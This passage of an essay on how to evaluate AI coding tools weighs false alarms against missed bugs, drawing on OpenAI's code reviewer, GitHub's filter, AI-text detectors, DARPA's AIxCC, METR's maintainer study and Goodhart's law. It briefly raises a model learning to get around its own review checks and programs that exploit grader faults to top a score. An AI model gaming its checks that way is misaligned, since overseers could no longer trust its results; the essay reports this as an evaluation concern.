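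Rule A becomes worthwhile once catching a vulnerability saves about 25 hours, and catching a serious one could easily save more. However, rule A raises 510 alerts a day, which would take 85 hours to check at ten minutes each. The formula counts those hours but assumes that someone is available to work them. If the staff can check only 40 alerts, they would find ten times as many vulnerable changes under rule B as under rule A. A team with a fixed number of reviewers therefore has to add to V the value of what they could have found in the time each check takes, or set a separate limit on the number of alerts.

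### OpenAI's code reviewer

OpenAI chose to miss some bugs so that the reviewer would raise fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues argue that protective tools often fail because they are impractical, even when they work as designed. Developers bypass slow or noisy tools, and a reviewer can't catch bugs if nobody reads its comments. The team therefore worked on the share of useful comments before the share of bugs found.

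*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes the same trade-off in an earlier OpenAI project, CriticGPT, a model trained to critique code from ChatGPT. Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more invented ones and more trivial complaints. The researchers controlled the balance by generating 28 samples per piece of code and picking the critique with the highest total of its quality score and a bonus for each passage it criticised. A larger bonus selected longer critiques. Trębacz and colleagues drew on this work but considered CriticGPT unsuitable for everyday use because OpenAI had built it for simpler tasks.

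Some later changes helped reviewers catch more problems while raising fewer false alarms. Many older reviewers saw only the lines that had changed. Given just those lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems in recent changes to popular open-source projects, but it also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole project and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for review improved the results further. Any one reviewer still has to trade missed problems against false alarms, but a better reviewer can catch as many problems with fewer false alarms.

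The checker that OpenAI uses while training a model to write code needs the opposite balance. Its priority is to catch as many mistakes as possible, and Trębacz and colleagues accept a checker that is too sensitive. No person reads each finding during training, so V in the formula is close to zero, and a false alarm wrongly marks down one attempt among many. A missed bug, however, may teach the model to write more bugs like it. The training checker can also have extra information about what the task required, while a reviewer of real code often has to guess what the developer intended. Trębacz and colleagues warn that using the same checker for both jobs risks failing at both.

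By October 2025, the reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside OpenAI. It commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely. Authors changed their code after 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of the comments on pull requests written by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to its comments were positive.

If 46% were the reviewer's precision, these comments would clear the 37.5% minimum in the example above and gain about seven minutes each. With the same V and F, they would break even at a saving of about 45 minutes. But a code change is itself a proxy for a correct comment. An author may edit the code just to satisfy the reviewer, or leave a real but minor bug alone. At OpenAI, authors often had Codex make the change for them, so going along with a doubtful comment took little effort. The seven-point difference between the two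 kinds of code is equally hard to interpret. Trębacz and colleagues take it as a sign that the reviewer works about as well on Codex's code as on people's. They watch this comparison because the same model writes and reviews the code and might learn to get around its own checks. They acknowledge, though, that the two groups of pull requests may differ in other ways.

These figures don't include missed bugs. The reviewer left no comment on 64% of the pull requests that Codex wrote, and the figures don't show how many of those were sound. To estimate the detection rate, the team used a collection of bugs that an earlier reviewer had reported and people had confirmed. Even with a small computing budget, the new reviewer found a large share of the severe ones. But the collection could not include bugs that nobody had noticed, and the test could not show whether a new finding was correct.

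Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer accepted changes now need a later bug fix. This measure is much closer to what a software company wants, but they give no figure for it. They worry that teams will start to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe. That would make each missed bug more harmful, because developers would no longer look for bugs themselves.

### Capping one kind of error

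When the harm from each kind of error is hard to quantify, evaluators can instead set the highest acceptable false positive rate and seek the highest detection rate within it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out this approach in 1933 and proved that no rule with the same false positive rate detects more than the following one. For each case, the evaluator calculates how many times more likely the evidence would be if the case were real than if it were harmless, then flags the cases with the highest ratios first until the false positive rate reaches the cap. Real detectors can only estimate this ratio, so their results fall short of the ideal, but evaluators can still set a cap and compare detection rates for any detector that produces a score. They can also set a minimum detection rate and seek the fewest false positives.

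GitHub used that second form for secret scanning, its service that looks for passwords, access tokens and similar credentials that developers have left in their code by mistake. Many strings look like credentials but are not, and developers waste time investigating them. GitHub built a filter on a language model to remove these false alarms. Its engineers set three kinds of criteria:

- the target was fewer false positives, and hence higher precision;
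- recall was a safety constraint, and a version could advance only if any drop stayed within a range fixed in advance;
- latency, cost, reliability and compatibility with the existing system were further guardrails, meaning limits that a version had to respect however well it did on the target.

A version that broke the recall limit would be rejected even if it removed far more false alarms than a version that stayed within the limit and went on to further testing. GitHub set the limit because hiding a real credential can do more harm than asking a developer to look at one more alert.

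OpenAI was willing to give up some recall for its Codex code reviewer, and it makes sense that GitHub was less willing to do so for its alert filter. A comment the reviewer holds back leaves the developer no worse off than having no reviewer, but an alert the filter hides is a warning the old system would have given.

On GitHub's offline test set, the filter removed 95% of the false positives and kept recall within the limit. GitHub has not published the limit or the recall, so outsiders cannot tell how good this result is. A filter that deleted 95% of all alerts at random would also remove about 95% of the false positives. Suppose a project had 1,000 alerts, 300 of them real. GitHub's filter would leave 35 false positives. If it also hid 1% of the real credentials, developers would miss 3 of them, and if it hid 10%, they would miss 30. Precision would be about 89% in both cases, so publishing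 it would not have helped much either.

Errors were also hard to count because not every alert that developers dismissed was a false positive. Developers also close alerts because they have replaced the credential, accept the risk or need to unblock their work. GitHub recommends checking important or ambiguous groups by hand. It also kept distracting strings in the test cases, which revealed that the model sometimes assessed a suspicious-looking value near the intended one. GitHub treated the offline result as grounds for a controlled trial with real users, not as proof that the filter would work in production.

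### Policy caps for detectors of AI-written text

Capping false positives makes sense when a false alarm harms someone who has no say in the decision. For example, a school that screens essays for AI-written text benefits from correct detections, but its mistakes harm the students it wrongly accuses. In their University of Chicago working paper *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared detectors with this kind of decision in mind.

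The researchers collected 1,992 passages that people had written before 2020: news articles, blog posts, product reviews, restaurant reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. They then had four language models each write a counterpart to every passage, similar in content and length. Three commercial detectors (Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero) and an open-source detector based on an older model, RoBERTa, scored all the passages.

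The detectors' scores can't be compared directly, since 0.5 from one doesn't mean the same as 0.5 from another. A common solution is to set each detector's threshold to maximise its detection rate minus its false positive rate. But this gives both rates equal weight, however serious a school considers false accusations. Jabarian and Imas instead set a "policy cap", the largest share of human-written texts that a detector may wrongly flag. They adjusted each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compared how many AI-written texts the detectors then missed. The ranges below cover the four language models.

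| Cap on human texts wrongly flagged | Missed by Pangram | Missed by OriginalityAI | Missed by GPTZero | Missed by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.1–0.35% | 0.8–23.0% | 100% | over 99% |
| 1% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.2–2.9% | over 99% |
| 5% | 0–0.1% | 0–0.8% | 0.2–2.9% | 97–98% |

Pangram came first at every cap, but second place depended on the cap. At 0.5%, OriginalityAI was second and GPTZero was useless. At 1%, GPTZero beat OriginalityAI on texts from three of the four language models. At 5%, OriginalityAI was ahead again on all four.

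GPTZero collapses suddenly because of the way it scores passages. Its false positive rate was 0.71% at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, so about 14 human-written passages must have had scores near the top of the scale. Apparently no threshold could separate them from the AI-written texts, and the only way to get below 0.5% was to flag nothing. Caps in general have this weakness, unlike the cost formula, which has no cutoff. A detector that exceeds the limit by a fifth of a percentage point gets no credit for finding nearly all the AI-written texts, and staying well below the limit earns nothing extra.

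The sample is also too small for the strictest caps. One false alarm among 1,992 passages is a rate of 0.05%. Jabarian and Imas tested a cap of 0.01%, which a detector could meet on this sample only by flagging no human text at all. They list Pangram's rate at that cap as 0.05%, five times the limit. Even a 0.5% cap allows only about ten false alarms, a number that a true rate anywhere from roughly 0.25% to 0.9% could plausibly produce. They also set the thresholds on the same passages they used to measure the results, which ensured that the detectors would come close to the caps. A school that copied a threshold from this study might find that the false alarm rate on its own students' essays exceeds the cap. It would have to set the threshold on texts like those essays and check it on others.

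A cap on the false accusation rate implies a judgment about how much worse a false accusation is than a miss, even if nobody states it. For example, OriginalityAI misses 23.0% of texts from Claude Opus 4, the model whose writing it missed most often, under a 0.5% cap and 13.7% under a 1% cap. If half of all texts are AI-written, relaxing the cap adds about 19 correct detections for each additional false accusation, so a school that keeps the stricter cap is treating one false accusation as worse than 19 misses. If only one text in 20 is AI-written, the ratio is about one to one. The same cap therefore implies very different judgments at different base rates, and a school that chose it for one might not want it for the other.

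### The prices implied by a competition's scoring rule

Scoring rules also implicitly assign weights to errors. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) was a two-year competition for systems that find and repair security flaws without human help. In the 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real open-source programs, most of which contained flaws that the organisers had planted. The rules penalised inaccurate submissions. According to the scoring guide (AIxCC, 2025), the organisers wanted scores to reflect a system's value to open-source maintainers and contributors, and to discourage teams from submitting guesses in bulk.

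A system earned up to 2 points for an input that proved a flaw by crashing the program, up to 6 for a patch, and up to 1 for judging correctly whether a given security report was true. Most of these values fell by as much as half as the deadline approached. It could earn more by correctly pairing its findings, for example by linking a patch to the crash it prevented. The organisers added up the points for each software project and multiplied the total by

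1 − (1 − r)⁴

where r is the share of the system's counted submissions on that project that were accurate.

The fourth power makes the penalty very small at high accuracy. A system loses 0.01% of its points at 90% accuracy, 6% at 50%, and 13% at 40%. The loss becomes severe only below 40%, reaching 41% at 20% accuracy.

The list of what counted as inaccurate also reflects judgements about how serious each kind of error is. It included crash inputs that didn't crash the program, patches that fixed no known flaw and patches that duplicated another patch. A patch that broke the program's functional tests earned nothing but didn't lower r. The organisers reasoned that developers routinely submit a patch, see which tests fail and try again.

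The scoring rule could favor submitting a patch that was probably wrong. Suppose a system has proved one flaw, patched it and paired the two correctly, all at full value, earning 12 points from three accurate submissions. Three inaccurate submissions have reduced its score to 11.25. Another wrong patch would lower the score by about half a point, and a correct patch for a second flaw would raise it by about six, so submitting a patch raises the expected score if its chance of being right is above roughly 8%. A volunteer maintainer would probably want better odds. The rule was much stricter about pairings. A wrong pairing lost as many points as a correct one would have earned, so guessing raised the expected score only if the chance of being right was above about 50%.

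In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the organisers' data. The teams' patch accuracy ranged from 23.3% to 100%, whereas 91 of 99 scored pairings were correct. The heavier penalty may have made teams more careful with pairings, but pairing was also easier because most systems built each patch from the crash it was meant to prevent, so the match was already established.

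Mild as it was, the accuracy penalty decided second place:

| Team | Points before the penalty | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 393.2 | 0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | 0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 227.0 | 16.3 | 210.7 |

Only 31.7% of Theori's patches were accurate, and most of the inaccurate ones came in bursts on one or two projects. Without the penalty, Theori would have finished ahead of Trail of Bits. Second prize was $3 million and third prize $1.5 million, according to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025).

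Even with a published formula, people disagreed about which system was the most accurate. DARPA credited the winner, Team Atlanta, with the highest rate of accurate submissions, but Zhang and colleagues give it a patch accuracy of 83.8% and another finalist, Shellphish, 100%. Trail of Bits (2025) advertised 90% accuracy for its own system, while Zhang and colleagues put its patch accuracy at 79.2%. These figures probably cover different kinds of submission. The final scores also depended heavily on whether systems kept running, which the accuracy rule didn't measure. Team Atlanta built most of its lead after its closest rivals' systems had stopped working.

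### The objection that costs are guesses

Nobody knows exactly how much time a false alarm wastes, and the amount varies by team. Critics of cost-based evaluation can fairly say that it replaces a measured score with a calculation from made-up inputs. Trębacz and colleagues call their balance between precision and recall an "opinionated guess".

How much the guess matters depends on the other costs. With a checking cost of 10 minutes, the lowest acceptable precision is as follows:

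| Saving from a real bug | False alarm costs 0 minutes | 20 minutes | 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 17% | 38% | 58% |
| 600 minutes | 2% | 5% | 11% |

A team that expects to save 600 minutes per bug can know that a reviewer with 30% precision is worth having, even if the team is very unsure how much time a false alarm wastes. If it expected to save only 60 minutes per bug, it would need to find out more before deciding.

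The false-alarm cost is the hardest of the three to estimate because it includes lost trust, which builds up. The first wrong comment may irritate a developer for two minutes, but after twenty, the developer may ignore the next correct one. The formula treats F as a constant and each comment as separate, so it probably understates the harm from a noisy reviewer.

Some errors cause harm that has no agreed price. Jabarian and Imas calculated the average cost per correctly flagged text for each detector, which was 2.3 cents for Pangram, 4.2 for OriginalityAI and 5.7 for GPTZero. They did not try to put a price on a false accusation, which for most schools would matter far more than a few cents. A cap on the rate of false accusations is easier to defend, because people who cannot agree on how to price the harm may still agree that no more than one innocent student in 200 should be accused.

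Since the cost of each kind of error differs between users, a tool's developer can let users set the balance between false alarms and missed bugs. The Codex reviewer accepts instructions for a single task or from AGENTS.md, a file of a project's standing instructions for coding agents. Trębacz and colleagues tested instructions ranging from reporting only the most certain and serious bugs to sharing as many findings as possible, and the reviewer's precision and recall shifted accordingly.

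The internet company Cloudflare went further and built its own reviewer because the products it tried were not flexible enough. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes up to seven specialised AI reviewers and a coordinator that removes duplicates and doubtful findings. No formula sets the balance. Cloudflare wrote its judgements about cost into the instructions and rules:

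- The security reviewer has a list of things it must not flag, including theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. Cloudflare found such lists more valuable than instructions about what to look for.
- A single warning in an otherwise clean change does not stop its approval. Only a critical problem or a risk to the live service blocks the change.
- Any change to a file that looks related to security gets the full set of reviewers, however small it is.
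- A person can force an approval by writing "break glass", for instance to release an urgent fix.

The third rule applies the reasoning behind the cost formula within one company. A missed bug costs the company more in the code that checks passwords than in a help page, so it is worth spending more to find bugs in the password code.

Adjustable settings don't help users who keep the default, as many presumably will. Those users still rely on the developer's guess. Publishing results at several operating points helps even them, because it shows whether the guess matters. In the Chicago study, Pangram missed the fewest texts at every cap, so a school can prefer it without deciding how bad a false accusation is. To choose between OriginalityAI and GPTZero, the school does have to decide, because each is better at some caps. A single headline score wouldn't show whether the school needs to make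 that decision.

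## The view that the people who use the work should judge it

Before anyone can set a price or a cap on errors, someone must define what counts as an error. A maintainer, who helps decide which changes enter a software project, may refuse a correct fix because the project already has a function that does the same thing, or because the next version will drop the feature. The bug report mentions neither reason, and no test checks for them. People who hold the third view conclude that evaluators should ask those who will have to use or maintain the code, or observe what happens to it after delivery.

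### METR's maintainer study

The research nonprofit METR asked maintainers to review changes that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks and to say whether they would merge each one, meaning accept it into the project. METR published the results in March 2026 as *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*.

Four active maintainers took part, two from scikit-learn (a machine-learning library) and one each from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and pytest (a testing tool). Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of these changes, 265 had apparently passed the automatic tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes by human developers that the projects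 had merged years earlier. They knew that some of the changes came from people, but not which ones.

METR put each change into a private copy of the project as it stood at the time, and the maintainers reviewed it on GitHub, much as they would a pull request. They either accepted the change or requested revisions and gave their main reason for refusing it. Nobody had asked the agents to write tests, so METR told the maintainers to overlook missing ones, an instruction that favored the models. METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every change that had failed the automatic tests.

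The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, or 32 of 47. Since the projects had merged all 47, METR treated the shortfall as a sign of how strict or inconsistent its reviewers were, and adjusted for it as follows:

1. Take the share of tasks on which the maintainers would merge a model's change, for example 34%.
2. Divide it by the share of human changes they accepted, 68%. The adjusted merge rate is 50%.
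3. Do the same for the automatic score. All the human changes pass the tests, so this means dividing by 100%, which changes nothing.
4. Subtract the adjusted merge rate from the automatic score.

Averaged over the five models, the automatic score was 24.2 percentage points higher than the adjusted merge rate (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points higher than the unadjusted rate. These gaps imply that the models passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and that maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. Maintainers would therefore have rejected about 60% of the changes that passed the tests, or about 40% after the adjustment. METR describes the adjusted result as "roughly half".

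The 68% acceptance rate is the least certain number in the calculation. It comes from only 47 changes, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points at 54% and about 29 points at 80%. It would disappear only if the maintainers normally accepted no more than 39% of good human work.

The adjustment also assumes that the reviewers treated all the changes alike. Some may have recognised code already in their project, which would have raised the 68% and widened the gap. The human changes were also finished work that other developers had usually commented on before the merge, while each model had a single attempt.

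The results were similar under a more lenient standard. The maintainers also estimated, as a percentage, how close each change was to being mergeable, and they rated about 85% of the human-written changes at 80% or more. When METR counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the models' adjusted scores were still only about half their automatic scores.

### Why the maintainers refused changes

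METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. Some changes did not fix the problem or had bugs of their own, and some broke other parts of the program. Better tests could in principle catch these false passes. Other changes worked but were poor code, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. The tests in SWE-bench were never meant to check code quality.

The second kind of refusal can change how two models compare. GPT-5 passed the tests with 61 changes and Claude Opus 4 with 60, so a team choosing between them on test results would have had no reason to prefer either. But the maintainers found GPT-5's code substantially worse in quality than that of the Anthropic models.

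Maintainers' judgments and automatic scores also measure progress differently. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the share of changes that maintainers would merge barely rose, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. An automatic score would show this improvement but largely miss the one from Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was mostly in code quality.

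METR's evidence on the overall trend is much weaker. The merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic score, with a standard error of 5.5, which falls short of the usual 5% significance level. Counting only models that led the field when they came out cuts the difference to 4.1 points, well within the standard error of 12.1. On scikit-learn, the merge rate rose faster than the score. The blog Entropic Thoughts argued from the same data that merge rates had not risen for over a year, because a flat line predicted them better than a rising one, but five models are too few to settle which line is right.

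METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. The models could not revise their code after feedback, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. The reviewers lacked the automated checks that normally run on every pull request. The study covers one benchmark, one way of running the agents, and no model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so its percentages are little evidence about the models of late 2026.

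The closest follow-up with newer models is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells coding agents. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source maintainers helped to build its 150 tasks, which took about 40 hours each. A change passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on in review. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* says that the grading combines tests the agent never sees with a checklist, written by maintainers, that covers matters such as style and project conventions. Cognition reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro and says that even the best models struggled when the benchmark launched. Epoch AI takes its results from Cognition, so they are not an independent check.

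Cognition's FrontierCode also differs from METR's study in that maintainers had to write down their objections beforehand, while METR's reviewers looked at each finished change and could object to anything in it. Written criteria take much less work to reuse, but a maintainer who has not yet seen a new model's code may not think of everything that could be wrong with it.

### How often the tests rejected good work

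METR's method assumes that changes which fail the tests deserve to fail. To check this, the maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes covering 27 tasks, and found a valid change for only one task (3.7%). This seems hard to reconcile with OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark, which found unfair tests in more than half of the tasks it examined.

OpenAI and METR chose their samples differently and had reviewers judge different things. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model kept failing, which is where unfair tests are most likely to be. METR's 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check on three projects, and METR did not choose them at random. OpenAI's engineers judged the tests, while METR's maintainers judged particular changes. If an unfair test rejects a change that is wrong anyway, METR would not count that as an error.

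METR's standard for a valid change was also higher than OpenAI's. A change that fixed the problem in ugly code would count as valid for OpenAI, but a maintainer might refuse to merge it. Since the maintainers refused about 60% of the models' changes that passed the tests, they would probably also have refused many working changes that failed them.

One task in 27 is very little evidence, and the true share could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would merge 19% of all the changes that failed, METR's finding would still hold, but the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 points to about 12.

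### Counting what developers ship

The maintainers' decisions were hypothetical, and no project merged anything as a result. The alternative is to observe real work after delivery, as GitHub does when it tracks how developers respond to its alerts about leaked credentials.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub before and after they began using AI tools. They compared each with a similarly active developer from exactly a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI may be using it privately. They measured the change at successive stages of production, including commits (saved sets of related edits) and releases (numbered versions packaged for users). The table shows the average increase 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted each kind of tool.

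| Tool | Lines of code | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | 228% | 36% | 11% | 14% | 10% |
| Agents working alongside the developer | 741% | 109% | 65% | 26% | 20% |
| Agents working alone | 658% | 34% | 72% | 14% | not measured |

The paper's headline figures, a 180% rise in commits and a 30% rise in releases, come from adding up the effects of the three tools. No single group of developers showed the whole 180% rise, because the autocomplete figures come from people who adopted it in 2022 and the other figures come from people who adopted agents in 2025. The release total includes nothing for agents working alone, because they cannot publish releases.

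Demirer and colleagues explain the drop with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human work such as review and coordination. When they fitted the model to the autocomplete figures, they found that the two inputs were poor substitutes. Under the fitted model, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59%. Agents exceeded that limit, with 187% more files changed, which the researchers take as a sign that agents also help at later stages.

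The percentages are averages over developers, so a person who goes from one commit a week to three counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 110. Agents working alongside the developer raised commits by 217% in the least active quarter of developers and by 62% in the most active. The release figures also cover far fewer people, because the method requires at least one release before adoption. Among Claude Code users, the commit figure covers 17,346 developers and the release figure covers 2,800. Some of the drop between the columns could therefore be due to differences between the samples, although the paper finds the same pattern at every level of prior activity.

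Developers may also adopt a tool just as they get busy. To see how much this matters, the researchers repeated the analysis for Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% increase in commits, which is too small to explain the effect of agents.

The number of releases doesn't measure whether anyone wanted them. New apps in Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat. The share of new apps with fewer than 10 ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Either many of the new apps are poor or users have trouble finding the good ones, and the data aren't enough to tell which. The developer figures also exclude private code, and most companies keep their code private.

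### A company that doubled its merged changes

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, had access to such private code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year by using AI. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. These are the main changes over the period:

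| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level, but it is less certain how much of this increase AI caused. The main estimate is that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. It is based on each developer's output before and after adoption, adjusted for whatever affected the whole company in a given month. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI, found average gains of 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level. According to He and colleagues, these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

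The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers did not reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that their measures miss defects, service failures and code that is hard to maintain.

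The merge rate fell by six points, which they also call essentially flat, but the fall is noticeable at the new volume. Each developer went from about two unmerged pull requests a month to nearly seven.

The review figures make the other results harder to interpret. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, and the company closed the gap mainly with AI reviewers and automatic approval. The 85% merge rate in 2026 therefore isn't directly comparable with the 91% rate in 2024, when people had looked at nearly every change. The low revert rate is also hard to interpret, because someone has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it.

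The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new projects, where the gains were largest. In projects begun before 2022, adopting AI raised output by only about 12%, an increase that was not statistically significant. He and his colleagues therefore regard their results as an upper limit on what other companies should expect.

Field estimates vary widely with the method and period. In *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues used a program that recognises AI-written Python code to track 160,000 developers. They estimated that AI had raised the developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%.

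### Noise, cost and shifting standards

Critics of human judgement can point to METR's own baseline, in which experienced maintainers refused a third of the work that their projects had once accepted. This suggests that a single verdict is a poor guide to whether a change is good. Random disagreement averages out over many changes, and METR had enough of them to detect a gap of 24 points, but far too few to rank similar models. An evaluator would need about 1,500 reviewed changes from each agent to have an 80% chance of telling a 40% merge rate from a 45% one. METR had between 30 and 63 test-passing changes per model.

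Reviews on that scale would take too long for routine use. FrontierCode's 40 hours per task already add up to about 6,000 hours for 150 tasks. To save time, evaluators could run automatic tests on everything and have maintainers review a sample to find out how far the test score overstates the merge rate. But they would have to measure the overstatement again for each new model, because it differs between models, as it did between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

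Standards also differ from one project to another. In the LessWrong discussion *Are LLMs not getting better*, one commenter merges every AI-written change to a one-person project and deals with the problems later, because it is faster. In METR's study, the adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn and 43 for pytest, but only one maintainer reviewed the pytest changes, so the effect of the project can't be separated from that of the reviewer. Differing standards are a serious problem for a public ranking. They matter less to a company choosing a tool for its own engineers, because the tool needs to meet those engineers' standards.

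Changes in reviewers' thoroughness over time are harder to deal with. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests from 224 organisations with AI projects. From early 2024 onwards, humans consistently reviewed about 80% of the changes without detectable AI use. But reviewers came to write fewer comments per thousand lines on all kinds of changes, including these. If reviewers have become less thorough, the merge rate can rise while the code stays the same. Regularly repeating METR's baseline reviews of human-written changes would reveal such a shift, because the same changes would start to pass more often.

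A merge may not record a judgement. *On Autopilot* (2026) found that 79% of the merged open-source pull requests that people had written with AI had no review or comment from anyone but the author. Many of these people were probably approving their own work. A study that counts merges as approval would therefore treat thousands of pull requests as favourable judgements of the AI's work, even though nobody had judged it.

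Counting merges also gives a one-line correction the same weight as a month's work. To try to correct for this, Epoch AI had three AI models estimate how long an experienced engineer without AI would have needed to reproduce each of 7,524 merged changes to OpenAI's public Codex project. The result measures useful work better than a plain count does, but it depends on the models' estimates, and a change that takes a long time to write may still have little value.

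The most direct way to measure the benefit is a randomised trial, in which developers do some tasks with AI and some without. METR ran one in early 2025 and found that AI slowed experienced open-source developers by 19%. When it repeated the trial with newer models, some developers declined to take part or kept certain tasks out of the study, presumably because they didn't want to work without AI. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the raw data therefore probably understated the speed-up, and METR now considers this form of the trial unreliable.

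## The view that no fixed measure holds up once a system is optimised for it

At the software company that doubled its merged pull requests, people reviewed a shrinking share of them, so a merge became weaker evidence of good work. People who hold the fourth view expect any measure, including repaired tests and maintainers' verdicts, to weaken in a similar way once people work towards it or train a model on it.

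### Goodhart's law and its variants

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical pattern tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The better-known wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 article about audits of British universities. Neither sentence covers why the measure fails or whether the thing people wanted gets worse.

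Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguished four mechanisms, which often occur together:

- **Regressional:** the score contains error, so picking high scores also picks cases in which the error happened to be favourable.
- **Extremal:** very high scores occur in conditions that nobody had observed when they checked that the score tracked the goal.
- **Causal:** someone raises the score in a way that does nothing for the goal, as when a teacher alters pupils' grades.
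- **Adversarial:** someone with other aims acts on the score. In a story that may not be true, people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a reward for dead ones.

The main practical distinction for evaluating AI systems is between selection and diversion. Selection means picking the highest scorer from existing systems, and the result can mislead even if nobody has reacted to the measure. Diversion means that effort or training shifts away from whatever the score omits.

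### Picking the highest scorer

Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a coding agent. Their true success rates have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and the test adds random error of the same size. On average, the winner will score about 5.3 points above the group's mean, and half of that lead will be luck. Picking the winner is still sensible, because on average it is about 2.6 points better than a typical version, but its score will probably fall when the company tests it again.

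Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this effect is unavoidable with any inexact measure. But *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because anyone who knows the size of the random error can use Bayes' rule to estimate how much of a lead is due to luck.

Rare but very large errors are more dangerous. Suppose one program in 1,000 does nothing useful but exploits a fault in the grader to score higher than any program that does not exploit it. If a developer picks the highest-scoring of 10 programs, there is a 1% chance that the group contains such a program. With 5,000 programs the chance is over 99%, so choosing from more programs makes the result worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the outcome depends on how often the measure differs from the goal by a very large amount. They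 call the law "weak" when further optimisation does not help the goal and "strong" when it harms it.

Some people doubt that selection belongs under Goodhart's law. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the regressional variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and that any definition wide enough to include it would be very broad. The historical point seems right, since Goodhart was writing about attempts at control. The distinction also matters in practice because the remedies differ. Testing the winner on fresh cases shows whether its score was due to luck, but not whether effort was diverted from other work. If a team puts all its effort into detection, its detection rate does improve, and a second test will confirm the improvement.

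### Effort that follows the score

Economists studied diversion in workplaces long before coding agents existed. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute about paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

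In the model, a worker divides attention among several tasks, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total. The employer can pay a fixed sum plus a bonus proportional to measured results. The worker is willing to give a certain amount of attention without a bonus and, up to that amount, doesn't mind how it is divided among the tasks.

Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who renovates a house. The client can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not whether the contractor is courteous and careful. They assume that a job done without any care is worth nothing to the client, even if it finishes on time. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed pay better than an hour spent on care, though both take the same effort. The contractor puts every hour into speed, and the client gets nothing of value. A contractor on a fixed fee may work fewer hours but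 will divide them as the client asks, so the best bonus is zero.

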